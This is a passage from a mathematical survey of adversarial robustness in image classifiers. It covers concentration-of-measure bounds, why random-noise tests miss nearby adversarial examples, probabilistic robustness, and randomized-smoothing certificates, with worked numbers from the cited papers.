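Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the argument on an artificial task. Each data point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, moving each step back onto that sphere so that the correct label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. That is less than the distance to the outer sphere (0.3) and the distance between the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere (1.25). With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

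A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. If one αᵢ is larger than 1, the inner sphere sticks out of the ellipsoid along that axis. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside the range. The text gives 325 of them and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

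A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the coefficients' errors average out. If the coefficients were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.5, about 70% would be outside the permitted range, yet the network would misclassify fewer than one random point in a trillion. An attacker can cause an error by moving a point towards the axes whose coefficients are out of range. Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from perfect coefficients, further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

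They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If p is the error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The proof uses Lévy's theorem about caps. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all the points lie close to the equator, and a cap that holds a share p of the surface starts only a small multiple of that distance away from it. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with perfect accuracy, which the ellipsoid network reached with unlimited training data.

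### Any concentrated space

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. The paper's concentration function α(b) is the largest share of points that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half.

The proof first shows that if the test error p exceeds α(b₁), more than half of the data lies within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than b₁ from every error would make up at least half of the data, so the errors would have probability at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption. Applying concentration again to the majority within b₁ of an error shows that all but a share of at most α(b₂) of the data lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

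For many families of spaces, α(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂nb²), with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on the dimension. In those spaces all but a share γ of the data lies within

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/p)}+\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\,n}}$$

of an error. The list includes spheres, Gaussian distributions and cubes, with distances scaled so that the typical size of the space stays fixed as n grows. The generality costs some precision. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions with 1% test error, the general theorem puts 99% of points within 0.26 of an error, while the exact cap calculation gives 0.21.

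The theorem also covers attacks that may change a few coordinates by any amount, as long as the coordinates are independent. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image were independent and the test error were 1%, an attacker could cause an error on 99% of images by changing at most 85 pixels. Real pixels are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated.

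### Images from a generator and images in a cube

An image generator turns a list of k random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that natural images come from such a generator, with standard Gaussian latent vectors. They also assume that it is smooth. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. For any classifier that gives no label to more than half of the images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the latent space then yields

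$$\Pr[\text{a change of length at most } \eta \text{ alters the label}] \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} .$$

A perturbation of length 2L is enough to change the classifier's label for at least 83% of images. If images are scaled to a typical length of √k, like the latent vectors, and L = 1, this perturbation is a fifth of an image's length for k = 100 and a fiftieth for k = 10,000. The perturbed image can itself be an output of the generator, so the attack can stay within the set of natural images.

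Fawzi and colleagues' result applies to any classifier, including a person. They conclude that if human vision resists small changes, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions cannot be a correct model of natural images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, work directly with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that images are points in a cube. They describe each class by a probability density, and U is the highest value that it reaches. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube's volume, a random image of that class is already misclassified or lies within ε of a different label with probability at least

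$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which is a typo. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the theorem's proof to correct it in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and more than 99% of images are within a distance of 1 of a point with a different label. By comparison, two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically about 22.6 apart. But the bound weakens in proportion to U, and U is very large if a class fills only a small part of the cube.

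### Wrong answers and changed answers

The four results do not all mean the same thing by an adversarial example:

| Setting | What counts as an adversarial example | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | A wrong answer | No |
| Any concentrated space | A wrong answer, judged by the true label of the altered input | No |
| Smooth generator | Any changed answer, right or wrong | Yes |
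| Cube | An answer that differs from the original image's label | Yes |

For small changes to photographs the definitions usually agree, but in the theorems the difference matters. The first two results start from existing errors and show that other points lie near them, so they don't apply to a classifier without errors. The last two assume only that a classifier uses several labels. If classes fill the space and touch one another, even a perfect classifier must have a boundary near most images, and an image pushed over it may really have changed class. In both of these results, a cat picture changed into a dog picture would count as an adversarial example even if the classifier correctly labels it a dog.

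### Whether real images are concentrated

The premise is that every set with enough probability must be close to most images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a counterexample for MNIST, a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. In principle, a classifier could therefore make slightly more errors but keep them about five times as far away.

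Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for such sets systematically. They tried half-spaces along the main directions of variation in the data, and along directions between these and the single-pixel axes, and kept the one that gained the fewest images when expanded. On simulated Gaussian data, where the correct answer is 84.13%, the search gave 84.18%.

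For CIFAR-10 they set the test error at about 5% and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best half-space contained 5.2% of test images, and expanding it by that amount raised the share to 6.3%. An earlier method by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans had put the expanded share at 18.1%. The distribution of CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with 5% test error that withstands every such attack on 93.7% of images. The standard network of Salvatore and colleagues has about the same test error, but attacks of this size reduce its accuracy to zero, and concentration accounts for roughly one percentage point of that drop.

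This is strong evidence against the premise, but it concerns a hypothetical classifier that is right everywhere outside the half-space, and nobody knows whether training could produce one. The experiments also limit the change to each pixel, and a limit of 8/255 allows every L2 change only up to a length of 0.03, so the MNIST example is more direct evidence for L2 distance.

### Localized classes and higher resolution

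A robust classifier can exist if each class occupies a small region and the regions are well separated. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this precise in *Adversarial examples might be avoidable*. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, a class is localized if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−an), for some positive a. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, at a rate that depends on the size of the permitted change. It is sufficient for the classes to be localized and far enough apart.

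Exponentially small volume is less exotic than it sounds. A box with sides of 0.45 already has a volume of about e^(−0.8n). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the class's main directions of variation, and defined the localization index

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

The quantity e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's widths. For VegSeed, a set of photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, the average index rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the mean width shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The index also rose for Food-30, which covers 30 kinds of dish, and for ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI generators made a picture.

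These values make the cube bound useless. A class inside such a box has a U of at least e^(λn), so the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about √(λ/π) times the cube's diagonal. For VegSeed, that distance is 28 at 32 pixels (half the diagonal) and 160 at 96 pixels (96% of the diagonal).

The index probably overstates how much the classes separate as resolution rises. The researchers needed at least 30,000 altered copies per class to fill out the box, and for VegSeed they made these from only 300 originals. Neighbouring pixels also become more alike at higher resolution, which flattens the box without making classification easier. In the extreme case, where each pixel is copied into a block of identical ones, the box has zero volume. Shafahi and colleagues proved that this kind of enlargement leaves the fundamental limits on robustness unchanged relative to the image's length. A fairer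 comparison is with the box around the whole dataset, whose index for VegSeed rose from 0.43 to 2.31. The classes still became more localized than the whole dataset, but by much less.

The trained networks did not become more robust with greater localization, even though it removes an obstacle to robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate at which PGD fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network in each case, with L2 lengths calculated from the mean squared changes.

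| Dataset and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed, L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 |
| Food-30, L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.328 |
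| ResynthDB, L2 length | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

From 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB, so attacks became easier by this measure. But the total L2 length, the measure used for r throughout, increased in all three.

If higher resolution only meant copying pixels, the L2 distance to the nearest error would grow 6.25-fold and the mean squared change would stay the same. If that distance stayed fixed, as the cube bound suggests for evenly spread classes, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. The results generally lie between these two cases, with errors moving farther away but by much less than the images grew. Some networks did worse than the second case. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the L2 distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

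The data still seem to matter. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The two datasets have the same number of classes and, at this size, almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which are less tightly packed. It is an open question, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write, how much of the vulnerability comes from the data and how much from the networks.

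### Vulnerability from random weights

Some theorems attribute adversarial examples entirely to the network. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, fixes an arbitrary input and draws the network's weights at random. An adversarial example here is a nearby input for which the output has the opposite sign, whether or not either answer is right.

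The proof uses rotations. In a convolutional network, each position of the input has several channels, such as red, green and blue. If the first layer's weights are drawn at random with no preferred direction, rotating the input's channels has the same effect as drawing a new first layer. For activation functions that satisfy s(−x) = −s(x), and an even number of channels, the rotated copies of the input divide evenly between positive and negative outputs. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost every copy is close to copies with positive outputs and to copies with negative outputs. Because the weights are random, the same is almost certainly true of the original input. A second theorem gives a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth.

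The guaranteed distance is roughly the input's length divided by the square root of the number of channels. A colour photograph has three channels, so the result is not useful for ordinary images when the first layer is convolutional. In a fully connected network, every coordinate counts as a channel. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, the first theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, a sign change within about 0.23 times the input's length. Earlier proofs for fully connected networks also showed that gradient methods find such changes, whereas Daniely proves only that they exist. Training changes the weights, so these results do not apply directly to trained classifiers, but they show that nearby label changes can occur without concentration in the data.

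### What the Gaussian version gives up

Researchers choose the Gaussian noise distribution themselves, so they can prove that it concentrates around any image, however localized the image classes are. A small error rate in noise therefore guarantees nearby errors, while a 5% test error on CIFAR-10 guarantees almost nothing about how close errors are.

However, the guarantee covers only noisy copies of images, whereas the data version would cover the clean test images if its premise were true. It also starts from the error rate in noise instead of ordinary test error, which developers measure anyway. If a classifier makes no mistakes in noise around an image, the guarantee doesn't apply there. The inequality can explain why errors are close to noisy images once a network fails on some of them, but not why the network fails in noise at all.

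## Why random-noise tests can miss nearby adversarial examples

A tester can add random noise to an image thousands of times without causing an error, even though an error lies many times closer to the image than any of the noisy copies do. Sutton and colleagues call this the "paradox of apparent stability". A flat decision boundary and noise of limited length are enough to produce much of this effect, even without hidden pockets of error.

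### A bound for noise of limited length

Their first theorem takes a point at distance ε from a flat boundary and draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball centred on the nearest boundary point, with radius √(δ² − ε²). Volume in n dimensions grows with the n-th power of the radius, so when n is large, even a slightly smaller ball has a tiny share of the larger ball's volume.

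For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is below 10⁻²⁷ when the noise is five times as long as the smallest harmful change. When the noise is ten times as long as that change, the bound is about 1 in 10 million, compared with the rate of 1 in 70 million given earlier. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples a tester would need to expect even one error grows exponentially with n. They raise the same objection to methods that certify robustness with random noise.

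### Fixed noise scale and fixed noise length

The half-space formula is consistent with this, even though n does not appear in it. Both results describe the same geometry and differ only in which quantity is held fixed. The flat-boundary calculation showed that noise of length ℓ crosses a boundary at distance r with a probability of about Φ(−r√n/ℓ). If σ is fixed, the dimension cancels out because ℓ grows like √n, but if ℓ is fixed, σ shrinks and the error rate falls exponentially with n. The table shows both cases for a boundary at distance 0.233.

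| Input coordinates (n) | Noise length at σ = 0.1 | Error rate at σ = 0.1 | σ at noise length 5.54 | Error rate at noise length 5.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.8 | 1% | 0.198 | 12% |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 12,288 | 11.1 | 1% | 0.05 | 2 in a million |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 1% | 0.014 | less than 10⁻⁵⁹ |

For the CIFAR-10 row, the theorem gives an upper bound of 3.3%, which agrees with the exact 1%.

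A tester can use longer noise. With σ = 0.07, 2,000 tries have a better than even chance of crossing this boundary at any n. The noise is then about 17 times as long as the smallest harmful change for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 117 times as long for a 224 × 224 photograph. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with n only if the noise has to stay short. But longer noise tests the classifier far from the image, where the boundary may have a different shape.

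### Margins that hide a nearby boundary

Sutton and colleagues also prove results for whole classes of data. In their two-ball model, each class lies in a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2ε apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the classes. The data can be uneven within each ball, but no region can be more than A times as dense as it would be under a uniform distribution, where A is a constant.

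With ε = 0.05 and evenly spread data, the balls overlap almost completely, yet the classifier is about 99.7% accurate in 3,072 dimensions. As on the concentric spheres, a random point's position along any one line varies very little, here by about 0.018. Half of the points are therefore within 0.05 of the boundary, and over 99% within 0.1. An attacker can find the shortest route to the boundary by following the gradient.

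Random perturbations have little effect by comparison. Noise of length 0.5 raises the error rate only from about 0.3% to 0.7%. With noise of length 2.5, longer than the diameter of either ball, the error rate is about 15% in 3,072 dimensions, 3% in 10,000 and below 10⁻¹² in 150,528.

The same perturbation also works on many points. In this example, if a perturbation moves one point 0.1 past the boundary, it has at least a 95% chance of also changing the label of another random point in the class.

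In the half-ball model, the classes do not overlap. Each class fills half of a unit ball, with a gap of 2ε between the parallel flat faces, and the classifier makes no errors on clean data. If there is no gap, a typical point in 3,072 dimensions is only 0.012 from the boundary, and noise of length 0.5 changes the label of about 15% of points. As the number of dimensions n grows, this share approaches arctan(δ)/π rather than zero, where δ is the noise length, because the typical distance to the boundary and the noise's movement towards it both shrink like 1/√n.

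With ε = 0.05, the typical distance rises to 0.062, and the same noise changes at most 5 labels in 100 million. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the classes hides the weakness from random tests. That is true for noise of this length, but the margin does not create the weakness. It makes the classifier slightly more robust by moving the boundary about five times farther away. In the half-space formula, the distance rises from 1.3 to 6.9 standard deviations of the noise.

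The two-ball results generalize to boundaries that are not flat but rise and fall relative to a plane with a slope of at most L. Noise of length δ can then reach a place where the boundary is up to Lδ closer than it is directly in front of the image, so the bound is useful only if the margin is larger than Lδ. For noise ten times as long as the margin, the slope must stay below 0.1, so even slight curvature matters.

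### What 2,000 random perturbations found

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a few classes of a German traffic-sign dataset into two-class tasks, one for each pair of classes. They trained a separate small network for each task and also tested two existing ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they computed the loss gradient once and changed the image along that direction by 256 different lengths, up to 5. If any of these changes caused an error, they applied 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of the length of the shortest successful attack.

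For the three smaller datasets, the test results in the table are medians over several pairs of classes. The last column is an original calculation for a single flat boundary at the distance the attack found.

| Data | Images with a successful attack | Of these, exposed by noise 5 times as long | Exposed by noise 10 times as long | Flat prediction, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% | 0.003% |
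| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 13% | 57% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | almost none | 2.5% | practically zero |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | almost none | 1.4% | practically zero |

An image counts as exposed if any of the 2,000 perturbations causes an error, so this test is much more thorough than measuring accuracy on one noisy copy of each image. Even so, noise ten times as long as the attack failed to expose more than half of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. The results varied between pairs of classes, from 5% for deer and horses to 59% for dogs and trucks.

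Sutton and colleagues list 784 input coordinates for Fashion-MNIST in their summary, and using that number would raise the flat prediction from 0.1% to 99%. But they copied each greyscale picture into three colour channels, so the network probably received 2,352 coordinates. Their attack measurements support the larger number. With n coordinates, the sum of the absolute changes can't exceed √n times the L2 length. For 784 coordinates that limit is 28 times the length, but for one pair of classes the average sum is 28.4 times the average length.

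With that correction, noise exposed far more images than a flat boundary predicts in all five rows. One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error, since it searched in only one direction. If the true distance on CIFAR-10 were the measured distance divided by 1.6, 2,000 tries would have a 41% chance of finding an error across a flat boundary. The traffic-sign results show that the attack did overestimate some distances. For one pair of classes, noise vectors no longer than the attack's perturbation exposed 1.8% of the vulnerable images, so these images had errors closer than the one the attack found.

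For two CIFAR-10 images, the half-space formula also predicts a closer error than the attack found. For a cat, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long caused errors. From that error rate, the formula predicts a boundary at distance 0.61. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a length of 0.39, and four of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long caused errors, which gives a predicted distance of about 0.20. A stronger attack such as PGD could test these predictions.

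Curvature could also explain the excess. If the nearest error is at distance 1 and the boundary curves around the image with a radius of curvature of about 130 in every direction, the second-order estimate also gives a 41% chance that noise exposes an error. Alternatively, the network may fail on heavily noisy images in general. The noise on the cat has a standard deviation of 0.35 per pixel value, and a network that was not trained on such images may tend to predict the same class for all of them. Such errors would be weak evidence about the boundary near the clean image.

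Sutton and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range only to display the pictures. The networks received the full noise, so clipping did not affect the comparison by shortening the noise, but some of the inputs that caused errors were not valid images.

### Noise as a check on defences

Noise tests are still useful for checking claims about defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise, including methods that reduced the number of brightness levels, compressed the image as a JPEG, removed noise or randomly resized the image. Other researchers had already broken these defences and shown that they mainly disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, but training on noise did.

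Random noise does not use gradients, so a defence cannot protect against it by hiding them. If a defence moves a roughly flat boundary farther from the inputs, the error rate under noise should fall. Ford and colleagues argue that this simple test could have shown the defences' developers that their methods did not work.

A defence can fail a noise test and still be useful. For example, the test would have wrongly counted against the adversarially trained MNIST network that thresholds its pixels.

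What a noise test can strictly disprove depends on the claim:

- **Robustness around noisy copies.** The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality can refute such a claim for any classifier. If 5% of copies at σ = 0.25 are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.41 of an error, so a claimed median distance of 0.5 must be wrong.
- **Robustness around the clean image.** Only an error closer than the claimed distance refutes the claim directly. Suppose a defence promises no errors within 0.5 of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise that stays within 0.5 has a scale of at most about 0.009, and a flat boundary at 0.25 is then 28 standard deviations away. Noise would practically never reach it.

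Testing with longer noise vectors can still cast doubt on a claim about how far away the nearest error is. If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, the half-space formula predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.233. A claim that the distance is 0.5 would therefore need to explain why the formula fails for that input.

Passing a noise test does not prove that an image has no adversarial examples nearby. If 2,000 noisy copies produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. At σ = 0.1, the half-space formula then puts the nearest error at a distance of at least 0.30. A million copies without an error would raise that distance only to 0.45. Neither distance is guaranteed, because the errors may not form a half-space. Both tests would almost certainly miss a small ball of errors next to the image.

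### Estimating very rare errors

Ordinary sampling is slow when errors are rare, since measuring an error rate of one in a billion takes billions of tries. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-level splitting, an older method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

The method needs a score s(x) that shows how close the classifier is to an error. It can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that x is an error when s(x) is at least zero. The tester sets rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K = 0, with L₀ = −∞, and writes

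$$\mu=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\left[s(x)\ge L_k \mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\right].$$

The program first draws ordinary noisy copies and sets the first level, L₁, low enough that a fair share of them reach it. Those copies become the starting points for sampling at the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero. If one sample in ten passes each level, six levels are enough to measure an error rate of one in a million. A thousand samples per level may then be enough where ordinary sampling would need many millions, although generating new samples at each level takes extra computation.

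This weakens the objection that noise tests need exponentially many samples. Measuring the rate of 1 in 70 million on CIFAR-10 takes only about eight levels. For noise of the same relative length on a 224 × 224 photograph, the rate is about 10⁻³²⁹. Ordinary sampling could never measure a rate that small, but it corresponds to only about 330 levels, because the number of levels grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially.

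The method works only if the score guides the samples towards the errors. If the network is confident and correct everywhere around a small pocket of errors, the score doesn't indicate that the pocket is there, and the program can miss it. Even a precise value of μ doesn't determine r if the boundary's shape is unknown, as in the earlier example of a bulging error set.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) extends this kind of estimation to cover random forests as well as neural networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that Webb and colleagues' estimator treats the network as a black box, while methods from 2023 are more efficient because they use the network's internal workings.

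### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers treat a low noise error rate as a goal in itself. An image is probabilistically robust at tolerance ρ if at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations cause an error. For Gaussian noise, this means μ ≤ ρ. Zhang and colleagues consider this more practical than worst-case robustness when an application only needs to keep the risk of error below a threshold. Probabilistic robustness suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but not attacks, because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

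Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proved that this goal can be much easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. Their proof uses a linear classifier, two Gaussian classes with opposite means, and perturbations drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of fixed radius. For any fixed ρ between 0 and one half, the gap between the lowest possible rate of robustness failures and the lowest possible ordinary error rate shrinks like 1/√n. The gap does not vanish when the classifier must withstand every perturbation.

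For example, suppose two Gaussian classes are equally common, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and means at distance 2 from the boundary. The best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of clean points. If every perturbation of length up to 1 must leave the classification correct, a point has to be on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 away from it, and 15.9% of points fail. If 1% of perturbations may cause errors, a margin of 0.042 is enough in 3,072 dimensions, and only 2.5% of points fail. If only one in a million may cause errors, 2.8% fail.

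Robey and colleagues describe this as avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the balanced example, however, the same classifier is best for all three goals, so worst-case robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy either. The number of points that meet each standard differs greatly because the noise length stays fixed as n grows, as in Sutton and colleagues' theorem.

Robey and colleagues developed a training method that samples random perturbations and concentrates on those with the highest loss. They tested it with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value and with PGD attacks of the same maximum size. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, where an image counts as robust to noise if the network classifies at least 99% of its noisy copies correctly.

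| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust to noise, all images | Robust to noise, relative to clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 84% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 98% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 94% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained network has the highest share of noise-robust images, but PGD fools it on almost every image. Zhang and colleagues object that the published code includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise. Dividing the share by clean accuracy roughly removes them, and the adversarially trained network then scores higher. Including them still makes sense for a user who cares about every mistake, so the ranking depends on whether the user wants to measure all errors or only those caused by noise.

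PRBench compares 229 trained networks on seven datasets and finds that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on uniform noise kept 99.12% of its correct predictions under noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 0.0%. A network adversarially trained with PGD kept 99.63% of its correct predictions under the same noise, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.34%.

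A flat boundary can produce such a contrast. If uniform noise changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.03, the distance the image moves towards or away from any fixed boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.017. An attacker with the same limit per value can choose the sign of every change and move the image about 1.3 towards a typical boundary, or 77 standard deviations. If the boundary is five standard deviations away, random noise crosses it less than once in a million tries, while the attacker needs less than a tenth of the permitted change.

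Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness to the same perturbations, but the reverse isn't true. If no perturbation within the permitted range causes an error on an image, random noise from that range can't cause one either. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe probabilistic robustness as coming "for free" with adversarial training, but not the other way round.

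## Turning noise robustness into an L2 guarantee by majority vote

A network that almost never errs under noise may still have an error right next to the clean image, and sampling cannot rule that out. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using a different classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no change to the image below a certain L2 length can alter the outcome of this vote. The half-space formula gives that length, and the proof assumes nothing about the network.

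### How the vote certifies a radius

Call the network f and the voted classifier g:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+z)=c\right].$$

Suppose that f gives the label A to a noisy copy of x₀ with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. In its two-class form, the theorem is

$$g(x_0+\delta)=A \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

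We can treat all labels other than A as one class, so this form works for any number of labels. If A is the correct label, the noise error rate μ is at most 1 − p. When μ equals 1 − p, R is the familiar −σΦ⁻¹(μ), because Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from below:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate A.
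2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true p is smaller.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), using the bound for p. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.25 and a bound of p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. To reach that bound, the classifier has to label about 99.1% of the 100,000 copies as A.

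Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, because the sample could have missed a few errors. If all N copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/N), where α is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate. The table shows the resulting maximum radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.1%.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
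| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

If the program also has an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up label, the theorem gives a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For example, if the winner has 70% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.23 instead of 0.13. Cohen and colleagues' program sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so it certifies a smaller radius than the theorem allows when the wrong votes are spread over many labels.

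### Deriving the radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, while the error set E stays in place. The proof looks for the largest share of the moved cloud that any error set with the same μ could contain. It compares how densely the new cloud and the old one cover a point y:

$$\frac{\text{density around } x_0+\delta}{\text{density around } x_0}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(y-x_0)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

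The Neyman–Pearson lemma comes from hypothesis testing. It shows that, among all sets with a given probability under one distribution, the set with the highest probability under a second consists of the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is largest. Similarly, a shopper with a fixed budget gets the most value by first buying the items with the best value for money.

The ratio depends on y only through δ·(y − x₀), and it rises as y moves in the direction of δ. The worst error set is therefore a half-space whose flat edge is at right angles to δ, on the side towards which the attacker moves. Its edge is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x₀. After the move, the edge is ‖δ‖ closer to the centre of the cloud, so the share of errors among the new copies is at most

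$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The label A keeps its majority as long as this share is below one half, which means ‖δ‖ < −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the theorem.

Lécuyer and colleagues had proposed the method earlier as PixelDP, and Li and colleagues had improved their guarantee, but both gave smaller radii than necessary. The radius of Cohen and colleagues cannot be enlarged without more information about f, because for every δ longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares at x₀, such as the half-space, has a different majority vote at x₀ + δ. If f is a two-class linear classifier, g is identical to f, and the certificate computed from the exact value of p equals the true distance to the boundary.

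### Why the same formula appears twice

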